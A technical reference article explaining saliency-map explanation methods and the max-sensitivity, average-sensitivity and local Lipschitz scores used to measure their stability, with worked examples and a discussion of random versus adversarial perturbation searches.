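# Max-sensitivity, average-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimates: measuring the stability of saliency maps

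## Saliency maps and why their stability is measured

A saliency map gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture. An explanation method takes a model and an input and returns such a map. Max-sensitivity, average-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly.

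Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, give a simple example of a saliency map. They trained a network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. One test image shows a Pomeranian dog and a ball. They slid a grey square across it and recorded the probability of "Pomeranian" at each position. When the square hid the dog's face, that probability fell sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. The drops in probability, plotted by position, form a saliency map for one network, one image and one class.

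### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional network passes 96 learned filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, over the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative responses with zero, and pooling keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's feature maps, so their units cover larger and larger parts of the image.

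A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. A 224-by-224 image cut into 16-by-16 patches yields 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds an extra class token, which it uses to make the prediction. In every layer, self-attention computes a weight for each pair of tokens and rebuilds each token as a weighted mix of all of them, so opposite corners of the image can interact from the first layer. Newer transformers change this design. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods on eight networks, including Swin, which limits attention to local windows, and EfficientViT, which uses a linear form of attention that requires less computation. The design matters because some explanation methods rely on quantities that only one kind of network has.

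### What each explanation method does

The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight indicates its importance. Near a given image, the gradient gives the weights of a linear approximation to the network. For colour images, they used the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's colour channels.

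Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Because of this multiplication, a black pixel always scores zero when software codes black as 0, and an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

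Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and x gets a score of zero. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies the average for each pixel by that pixel's difference from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, so in this example, with a baseline of x = 0, x gets a score of 1.

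SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* after tracking the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two pictures that look identical to a person. The derivatives varied widely, even though the network classified every picture on the line correctly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) define VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the maps instead of the mean, so it marks the pixels whose gradient varies most.

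*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated. As the gradient passes back through each ReLU, the method keeps a value only if it is positive and the unit was active for this image. Smilkov and colleagues found that its maps were the sharpest of the four kinds they compared, but were prone to failure on images with uniform backgrounds.

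Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) average the gradient of the class score over each feature map and use that average as the feature map's weight. They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero. On VGG, a standard convolutional network of the time, this gives a coarse 14-by-14 grid, which they enlarge to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average instead of a plain one, to emphasise positive contributions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), it was designed to handle several objects of the same class in one image.

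Attention Rollout applies only to transformers. At each layer, it averages the matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, to account for connections that carry tokens forward unchanged, and multiplies the result by the product from earlier layers. The class token's row of the final product gives a score for each patch. The calculation doesn't use class scores, so the map is the same for every class.

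The remaining methods only query the model. Occlusion is the sliding-square procedure. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. LIME divides the image into superpixels (clumps of similar neighbouring pixels) and hides random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs, with more weight on samples close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the map.

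SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It switches features one at a time from a baseline value to their actual value, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orderings. An image with 10,000 pixels has too many orderings to compute, so software estimates the average. The variant KernelSHAP does this with a regression like LIME's, using a special weighting.

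Two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and baselines of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". Real networks seldom come with a correct map to check against, and stability scores are appealing partly because they compare a method's map only with another map from the same method.

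### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a list of changes into a single number measuring their size. If one pixel in a two-pixel picture rises by 3 and the other falls by 4, the L2 norm of the change is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in either direction, here 4. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a grid of numbers, so it equals the L2 norm of the same numbers written in one row.

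The choice of norm matters much more for a photograph than for a two-pixel image. An L-infinity radius of 8, on the usual 0-to-255 scale, lets every value change by up to 8 at once. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change within that radius can have an L2 norm of about 3,100, whereas changing only one value by 8 gives an L2 norm of 8 (calculation made for this reference).

### Why people want stable maps

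Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations, provided the model's prediction also changes little. They reason that an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. Someone could also use a stable explanation in place of the complicated model to predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. Their example is a photograph that a network labels "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. A nearly indistinguishable copy gets the same label with probability 0.7307, but its plain-gradient map looks very different. They searched for the copy that would change the map most, so the example does not show how much maps usually change between similar images.

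The other worry is manipulation. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a doctor who uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. Someone who could alter the scan invisibly might move the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis of "malignant", so checking the label would not reveal the tampering.

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such alterations exist. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference activation back through the network. They first added random noise, moving each pixel up or down by 8. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224-by-224 image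 would share about 2% (calculation made for this reference), so the noise changed the ranking but did not completely scramble it. They also note that the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same.

Deliberate attacks changed the maps more. They altered the image in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to push the map further from the original, and kept only results that the network still gave the original label. In one case the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the focus of the map moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

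Kamath, Mittal and colleagues later qualified these findings in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023). They object that counting shared top pixels penalizes a shift of one or two pixels as much as a move across the image, which creates a "false sense of fragility". They repeated the attacks, but also counted a pixel as a match if it was next to a top pixel of the other map. For Integrated Gradients, agreement rose from near 40% to above 90% on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

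Some of that rise comes from the rule being more lenient. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, and the comparison used the top 100. If both sets of pixels were scattered at random, about 13% would match under the strict rule and about 70% under the looser one (calculation made for this reference). Real maps cluster, so their chance level will differ, but 90% is less impressive than it looks. The objection still weakens the evidence about random noise, but it doesn't affect the example of the truck and the cloud, where the highlighted region moved to a different object.

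### Stability of the map, stability of the prediction, and faithfulness

A saliency map can be unstable even where the prediction is stable. To a first approximation, a small change δ in the input changes the class score by the gradient multiplied by δ. It changes the plain-gradient map by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient varies. The gradient can therefore change quickly in a direction where the score is flat. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most damages the map with the one that most damages the prediction on 1,000 small photographs, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. Conversely, in a linear model H is zero, so the map for a given class never changes, even across a boundary where the predicted label flips.

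Faithfulness is a separate property that describes how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. An unstable map can be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently at those two points. Smoothing away that difference would make the map more stable but less accurate as a description of local sensitivity.

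A stable map can also be unfaithful. If a method gave every pixel the same score for every picture, its maps would never change and would explain nothing. Real methods can also miss what the output depends on. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show that guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", although the network computes a different score for each class. Grad-CAM highlights the cat for one class and the dog for the other. Measuring how much a map changes under noise would not reveal this difference between the two methods.

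Whether a saliency map should be more stable than its model depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, in a way that varies from picture to picture. They suggest that an engineer looking for a fault needs to see the noisy pixels, while someone who wants to learn about the pictured object needs a map that leaves them out. A stability score cannot determine which of these users a map suits. Without further tests, it also cannot determine whether instability comes from the network or from the explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem: no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method, so they turned to axioms instead.

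## What the three scores measure

All three scores measure how much a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly. Let x be the original input, y a slightly changed copy, and Φ(x) and Φ(y) the maps that one explanation method returns for them. The change in the map is the norm ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖. Max-sensitivity is the largest change over all copies within radius r of x, and average-sensitivity is the mean change over the same copies. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the map to the distance between x and y.

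### The local Lipschitz estimate

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The usual definition covers every pair of inputs, however far apart. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, used this global form to measure a property they called explanation continuity. Their measure is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in the saliency map to the distance between the inputs. The change is measured with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and the distance with the L2 norm.

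Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw no reason to expect similar explanations for very distant inputs. They therefore fixed one input, x, and compared it only with inputs nearby:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖₂ / ‖x − y‖₂, over all y ≠ x within r of x

Their printed formula has "argmax" where this one has "max". Argmax would return the input y instead of the ratio, but they report ratios.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also defined a version for data in which tiny changes make no sense, such as the categories in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. This version takes y only from other examples within the radius that are in the test set, which has about 600 examples for COMPAS. They call it a weaker notion of stability. The maximum over a few points can't exceed the maximum over the whole region, and an example with no neighbours within the radius gets no score.

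The same two researchers published a more general ratio in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). The networks in that paper first convert an input into a small set of concepts, such as the kinds of stroke in a handwritten digit. The ratio divides by the change in these concepts. For methods that score raw pixels, the pixels replace the concepts, which gives the formula above.

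Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of L is ideal for every purpose, and they use L only to compare methods. They also call it unitless, which is misleading for the plain gradient. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every derivative by 255 and multiplies every distance between images by 255. L becomes 65,025 times smaller, although the model and the picture are the same (calculation made for this reference).

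### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, began with the derivative of the map with respect to the input, moved on to the Lipschitz ratio, and settled on a simpler quantity:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

For the plain gradient, the derivative of the map is H, the matrix of second derivatives. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so H is zero inside each piece and undefined on the boundaries. A score based on H at a single input would make nearly every plain-gradient map look perfectly stable, even if the gradient were completely different a short distance away. Comparing maps at two separate inputs avoids this problem.

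The Lipschitz ratio also compares separate inputs, but Yeh and colleagues point out that it can be unbounded for gradient maps of ReLU networks. When an input crosses a boundary between pieces, at least one ReLU switches on or off and the gradient can jump. If it jumps, bringing two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary closer together shrinks the distance between them towards zero while the change in the map stays the same size, so the ratio grows without limit.

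Montavon and colleagues illustrate the jump with max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. The gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. Between the inputs (1, 0.999) and (1, 1.001), the output rises only from 1 to 1.001, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The L1 change in the map is 2 and the distance between the inputs is 0.002, so the ratio is 1,000. Halving the distance would double the ratio (calculation made for this reference).

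Max-sensitivity stays finite because the gradient can jump by only a limited amount. A network with a finite number of ReLUs has a finite number of on-off patterns, and each pattern gives one gradient, so no two gradients can differ by more than twice the norm of the largest. Yeh and colleagues state more generally that max-sensitivity is finite for any method whose scores are bounded. They also chose it because they could estimate it by random sampling, which the next section examines.

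Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that closely follows it, removes the jumps in the gradient. For softplus networks, Yeh and colleagues give an upper bound on the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient. The bound is the radius multiplied, for each layer, by a quarter of the squared norm of that layer's weights. This holds for one layer but can fail for more. For example, two softplus layers with weights of 1 compute log(2 + eˣ). At x = 0, the gradient of this function changes at a rate of 2/9, while the formula gives a maximum of 1/16 (calculation made for this reference). The gradient of a softplus network still has a finite Lipschitz constant in any bounded region, so its max-sensitivity falls towards zero as the radius shrinks. A ReLU network's gradient can jump by the same amount however small the radius is, if the boundary lies within it.

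### Average-sensitivity and its authorship

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) defined average-sensitivity in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It is the sum of the distances between the map for x and the map for each neighbour, with each distance weighted by a probability distribution centred on x. The neighbours are dataset examples within the radius for which the model gives the same output as for x. They also define a max-sensitivity over the same neighbours, and say they follow the convention of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Both scores are therefore closer to the COMPAS version of the Lipschitz estimate than to the score of Yeh and colleagues, which covers every possible input within the radius.

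Most later uses drop these restrictions. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, credit the definition to Bhatt and colleagues but write it as the expected change over random inputs. In the simplest case, every input within the radius is equally likely:

average-sensitivity = mean of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Other researchers credit average-sensitivity to Yeh and colleagues. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), for example, attributes both the maximum and the average to them. But Yeh and colleagues define only the maximum, even in their appendix. Two passages may have caused the confusion. The appendix reports average sensitivity over 50 instances, but this is the average of the max-sensitivity scores for 50 inputs. A theorem about smoothing also averages max-sensitivity over nearby inputs. Neither passage averages the changes in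 the map around a single input, so the credit for average-sensitivity belongs to Bhatt and colleagues.

### How the scores bound one another

For the same input, radius and norms, the scores always fall in this order:

average-sensitivity ≤ max-sensitivity ≤ r × L(x)

The left-hand inequality holds because a mean can't exceed the largest value in it. For any y within the radius, the change in the map divided by the distance ‖y − x‖ is at most L(x). The distance is at most r, so the change is at most r × L(x). The right-hand inequality follows because this bound also applies to the y that gives the maximum change.

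Yeh and colleagues state the right-hand inequality. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes max-sensitivity as a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Strictly, the lower bound is max-sensitivity divided by the radius r. Max-sensitivity itself is also a lower bound at the paper's radius of 0.1, but it might not be at a radius above 1.

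The condition about norms is easy to break. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide by the L2 distance, but their experiments search within an L-infinity radius because that is easier. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the two norms can differ by a factor of 388, so the guarantee weakens to max-sensitivity ≤ 388 × r × L(x) (calculated for this reference).

If the local Lipschitz estimate is the true maximum ratio, a low value therefore guarantees that max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity are also low. The reverse does not hold, because a method can have a very low average-sensitivity and a very high Lipschitz constant.

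### A worked example in one dimension

With a single input feature, the plain-gradient map is one number, the slope of the function. Take f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), which is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Let x = 0.99 and r = 0.05, so y ranges from 0.94 to 1.04.

The slope is 0 at x and 1 at every y above 1, so max-sensitivity is 1. The inputs above 1 cover a length of 0.04 in an interval of length 0.10, so average-sensitivity is 0.4. The ratio of the map's change to the distance from x is largest for inputs just above 1, where the map changes by 1 over a distance of about 0.01, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 100.

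For f(x) = x², the saliency map is the slope, 2x, so moving the input changes the map by twice the distance moved. If the input can move up to 0.05 from x in either direction, the max-sensitivity is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The average distance from x to a point in that interval is 0.025, so the average-sensitivity is 0.05. The local Lipschitz estimate is 2, because the ratio of the change in the map to the distance moved is 2 everywhere.

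The table gives these results along with those for other starting points, all with a radius of 0.05 (calculations made for this reference).

| Function | Input x | Average | Maximum | Lipschitz constant | r × Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | any | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.96 | 0.1 | 1 | 25 | 1.25 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.99 | 0.4 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
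| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.999 | 0.49 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |

As x approaches the kink at 1, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Max-sensitivity depends only on whether the kink lies within the radius, so it is 1 at both 0.96 and 0.999. Average-sensitivity rises towards 0.5, because nearly half of the nearby inputs lie past the kink when x is very close to it. For x², max-sensitivity exactly equals the radius r times the Lipschitz constant L, because the saliency map changes at a constant rate throughout the radius.

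Bhatt and colleagues require the output to stay the same, which would bring both max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity to zero in the ReLU example. At x = 0.99 the output is 0. Only inputs up to 1 share this output, and the slope is also 0 at those inputs. The requirement is much looser when the output is a classifier's predicted label, since many inputs with different class scores share a label.

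### What each definition leaves out

Subhash and colleagues compare the formulas researchers use for properties of explanations, because papers often used the same name for different quantities or different names for the same quantity. They note that a map can have bounded max-sensitivity without being continuous. In the ReLU example, max-sensitivity never exceeds 1, even though the map jumps.

They explain that a bound on the Lipschitz ratio is stricter because it forces the map for y to approach the map for x as y approaches x. This guarantees continuity only at x. At x = 0.99, for example, the ratio is finite even though the map jumps at 1, which is well within the radius. Ruling out jumps throughout the region would require bounding the ratio for every pair of inputs in it, which is the definition of Montavon and colleagues applied to a small area.

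Subhash and colleagues describe the Lipschitz score in words as the maximum change in the map divided by the size of the region, but their formula takes the largest ratio, over all y in the region, of the change in the map to the distance between x and y. At x = 0.99 the description gives 1 / 0.05 = 20 and the formula gives 100, so anyone implementing the score should follow the formula.

If the map is differentiable, the ratio approaches the norm of its derivative at x as the radius shrinks to zero. For x², the ratio is 2 at every radius. For the ReLU function at 0.99, the ratio is 100 when the radius is above 0.01 and 0 when it is below. A Lipschitz estimate therefore means little unless its radius is stated, even though the formula divides by distance.

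Dividing by distance also hides how much the map changed. If the scores in a map change by 0.001 when the input moves by 0.00001, the ratio is 100, as in the ReLU example, but nobody looking at the heatmap would see a difference. Max-sensitivity would record a change of 0.001. However, it would give the same value whether the change happened close to x or only at the edge of the radius, and whether it affected one nearby input or nearly all of them.

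Subhash and colleagues give this last weakness as their main reason for using an average. If a map varies smoothly except at a few isolated points, those points determine both the maximum change and the maximum ratio, but they have little effect on an average. Random samples also give an unbiased estimate of the average, whereas the other two scores require a search for a maximum. Whether isolated points should count for little depends on the reason for measuring stability. Random noise will rarely land on them, but an attacker like the one in the biopsy example would be looking for them.

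With many input features, an average can hide even a smooth, simple instability. Take f = x₁², where x₁ is one of the 150,528 values in a colour image, and let r be an L2 radius of 0.05. Max-sensitivity is 0.1, as before, but average-sensitivity drops from 0.05 to about 0.0002, because a random change is spread over all the values and hardly moves x₁. If f is instead the sum of the squares of all the values, max-sensitivity is still 0.1 and average-sensitivity is almost the same (calculations made for this reference). A large gap between the two scores can therefore mean that a map is unstable in only a few directions. From the average alone, you can't tell such a map from one that changes very little in every direction.

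Subhash and colleagues see a drawback in the stricter guarantee, which keeps a method's Lipschitz ratio below a fixed limit. Under that limit, maps can respond only weakly to small changes in the input, including changes that alter the model's prediction. They recommend making maps as stable as possible while requiring them to be faithful. The same objection applies to a tight limit on max-sensitivity, which also restricts the map at every input within the radius.

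All three scores also scale with the map's values, so doubling every entry doubles each score. Subhash and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw scores between methods whose maps have different numerical ranges. Dividing by the map's magnitude is a common remedy, but it introduces other complications.

Hsieh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing sets of pixels. They keep the top 20% of pixels in each map and measure what fraction of the original set remains after the input changes. Their score is meant to be 1 minus the smallest overlap within the radius. The printed formula subtracts the largest overlap, which would always give a score of zero, because the radius includes x itself, whose set overlaps completely with itself. They clearly intended the smallest overlap, because they explain beside the formula that a score of 1 means the two sets have no pixels in common for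 some nearby input.

On MNIST digits with a radius of 0.1, the reported scores are 0.45 for the plain gradient, 0.38 for Integrated Gradients and 0.85 for a random choice of pixels. Two random sets that each contain 20% of the pixels share a fifth of their members on average, so a single comparison would score about 0.80, and taking the worst of several comparisons raises that figure (calculation made for this reference). Because this chance level is easy to calculate, the scores are easier to interpret than a raw distance between maps. However, the score ignores any change that leaves the same pixels in the top 20%, even if their order reverses.

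## Choosing the perturbations and searching for the largest change

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are each defined as a maximum over every input within the radius, which is too many to test. Researchers therefore either try random inputs or search for one that changes the saliency map a lot. The largest change found in a random sample, called the sampled maximum, can be smaller than the true maximum, and for a photograph it can be hundreds of times smaller.

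### The procedure

1. Choose the class to explain and keep it fixed. Suppose noise changes the most probable label from "bull mastiff" to "boxer". If the software then explains "boxer", the two maps answer different questions, and the score counts that as instability. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses a fixed target class for this score. The choice between the raw class score and the log-probability matters too. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the raw score changes only when a unit switches on or off, while the gradient of the log-probability also changes as the probabilities shift.

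2. Draw the perturbed inputs. Uniform noise moves each value by at most r, so it stays within an L-infinity radius of r. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so its standard deviation is only a typical size. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to tables of data whose numerical features they had rescaled to the same standard deviation. That moves a feature by about as much as it normally varies between rows, so the "neighbours" were not very near. They also warn that altered inputs can look unlike the training data, which makes it hard to tell a failing model from a failing explanation.

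3. Recompute the map for each perturbed input. Keep every setting of the explanation method the same, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients or the number of samples for LIME. If the method uses random numbers, record the seed.

4. Take the norm of the difference between each new map and the original. For the local Lipschitz estimate, divide it by the distance between the inputs.

5. Combine the samples for each image. Average-sensitivity takes the mean, and more samples simply make it more precise. The other two scores take the maximum, which can only stay the same or rise as samples are added, so sampled maxima from different numbers of samples are not comparable. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 samples per image, *FRInGe* 10, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues only 3. Quantus' *Getting Started*, the guide to a software library for evaluating explanations, sensibly lists max-sensitivity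 with 10 samples and with 20 samples as two separate metrics.

6. Combine the images. The simplest choice is the mean, which Yeh and colleagues report. A few extreme images can dominate a mean, especially for the Lipschitz ratio, which has no upper limit near a kink. If 99 images score 2 and one scores 1,000, the mean is about 12 and the median is 2. The median describes the usual image better but hides the one bad case, so it is best to give both, along with the highest score.

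### Setting the radius

How large a radius is depends on the pixel scale. Yeh and colleagues used an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. If pixels run from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and a change that large is easy to see. On the same scale, the radius of 0.02 in *FRInGe* would be about 5 steps.

Many networks take standardised pixels, which the software produces by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet the standard deviation is about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale, so noise of 0.02 added after standardising changes the original pixel by only 0.0045, or about one step of brightness (calculations made for this reference). Two researchers could both report a radius of 0.02 but use noise that differs in size by a factor of more than four, if one adds it before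 standardising and the other after.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets the radius separately for each dataset, based on how far apart images of different classes lie. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA, a set of face photographs. MNIST allows a large radius because its digits are nearly black and white. The same radius would be a more severe perturbation for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

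### What random noise misses

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and uniform noise of radius 0.02 changes each one by a number drawn evenly between −0.02 and 0.02. The square of that number averages 0.02² / 3, so the squares add up to about 150,528 × 0.0004 / 3 = 20.07, and the L2 length of the noise is about √20.07, or 4.48.

That length varies by only about 0.1% from one draw to the next. The square of a single value has a variance of 4 × 0.02⁴ / 45. Variances of independent values add, so the sum of squares has a standard deviation of 0.02² × √(4 × 150,528 / 45) = 0.046, which is 0.23% of 20.07. Taking the square root halves that percentage.

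Now suppose that the map changes only when the input moves along one direction (one pattern of changes to the pixels), and that it changes in proportion to the distance moved. Noise of length 4.48 that matches this pattern exactly moves the input the full 4.48 along that direction. Random noise of the same length spreads over 150,528 perpendicular directions, with an equal share of the squared length in each on average. The typical movement along any one of them is 4.48 / √150,528, or about 0.0115. A typical random draw therefore understates the worst case by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of input values.

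Keeping the largest of many draws recovers little of this shortfall. If the pattern involves many pixels, the movement along it follows a bell curve, and the largest of 50 draws is about 2.5 times the typical one. The sampled maximum is still too small by a factor of about 155. Taking 10,000 times as many draws, or 500,000, only reduces that factor to about 80.

The result also depends on how the radius limits the noise. The table compares movement along the pattern that changes the map in three cases (calculated for this reference).

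| Limit on the noise | Pattern that changes the map | Largest possible movement | Typical random movement | Largest of 50 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of 4.48 | All values equally | 4.48 | 0.0115 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 for each value | All values equally | 7.76 | 0.0115 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 for each value | One value only | 0.02 | 0.0115 | 0.0196 |

Random sampling works well in the last row because at least one of the 50 draws will push a single value almost to its limit. It works badly when the map responds to a coordinated change in many values, which an attacker can arrange but random draws almost never produce.

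A real map usually responds to many directions, which brings the sampled maximum close to the average. Suppose it responds equally to 1,000 directions. Each random draw then combines 1,000 independent contributions, and the high ones offset the low ones. As a result, the draws differ by only about 2%, and the largest of 50 is about 5% above the mean. But the worst perturbation of the same length still changes the map about 12 times as much as a typical one, since √(150,528 / 1,000) is about 12 (calculations made for this reference). A sampled maximum close to the average is therefore not evidence that there are no worse inputs.

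Random sampling also makes the local Lipschitz estimate nearly redundant. If all the noise has almost the same length, the estimate divides every change by almost the same number. The max-sensitivity score in *FRInGe* divides by the length of the noise, so it is strictly a sampled Lipschitz estimate. For a 224-by-224 image, the two measures differ only by a constant factor of 4.48.

The effect appears in results from Huang and colleagues, who estimated both scores from 500,000 random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity was 38.5 and the Lipschitz estimate was 40.2. Uniform noise at their radius has a length of 0.96 on these images, and dividing max-sensitivity by that length gives 40.1. The same calculation gives their Lipschitz estimates for MNIST and CelebA to within 1% (calculations made for this reference). None of the random inputs lay much closer to the original image than that,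 where a kink could have produced a much larger ratio.

### Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's search

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst case instead of relying on random noise. They could not use gradient ascent to maximise the ratio for many explanation methods, because those methods have no usable derivative. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the inputs tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. They searched within a radius of 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and allowed 200 evaluations per search, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

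They first applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained on standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository. In one example, two almost identical rows from a dataset of Boston house prices got considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, they explained a logistic regression and used their version of the score for real examples, which needed no search.

They compared seven methods on 100 MNIST test digits, using a convolutional network: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The search found small changes that significantly affected the maps of all seven. LIME was the most sensitive, which they attribute to its use of whole superpixels. They also added Gaussian noise to one digit. The predicted probability barely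 moved, but the LIME and occlusion maps changed greatly. They conclude that methods that query the model with altered inputs are less stable than methods that use gradients.

The smaller budget for LIME and SHAP does not explain this result, because fewer evaluations would tend to make a method look more stable. The randomness in these methods is a more serious problem, discussed below. The search was also short for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 200 evaluations are too few to change each pixel separately. On ImageNet, the computation required limited them to a few pictures, including the bull mastiff. The scores are therefore lower bounds on the true ratios, and they did not compare the search with random sampling on the same budget.

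### Stronger searches

Huang and colleagues made that comparison with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random perturbations of an image and scores each by how much it changes the map. Perturbations that change the predicted class get a negative score. The algorithm picks parent perturbations with probabilities that depend on their scores, swaps half of the values between two parents to make new perturbations, and randomly alters a few values while staying within the radius. It repeats this 500 times. Like Bayesian optimisation, it needs only the maps and the predictions, so it works with any explanation method.

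Random sampling used the same 500,000 evaluations, and the results are averages over 100 images. The genetic algorithm found a max-sensitivity 2.4 times as large as random sampling did on MNIST, 8.5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as large on CelebA. For the local Lipschitz estimate, the factors were 5, 8 and 18. The algorithm was maximising the mean squared difference between maps, so a search aimed directly at either score might have found larger values. The gap grew with the number of values per image (1,024, 3,072 and 12,288 respectively), as the calculation above would suggest. But the networks and radii also differed, so image size may not be the only cause.

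They also estimated the probability that a random perturbation keeps the predicted class but changes the map greatly, meaning that its correlation with the original map falls below 0.4. In one comparison on ten images per dataset, the typical probability was about 1 in 200,000 for MNIST, 1 in 45 trillion for CelebA and 45% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result shows that some unstable maps are easy to find by chance.

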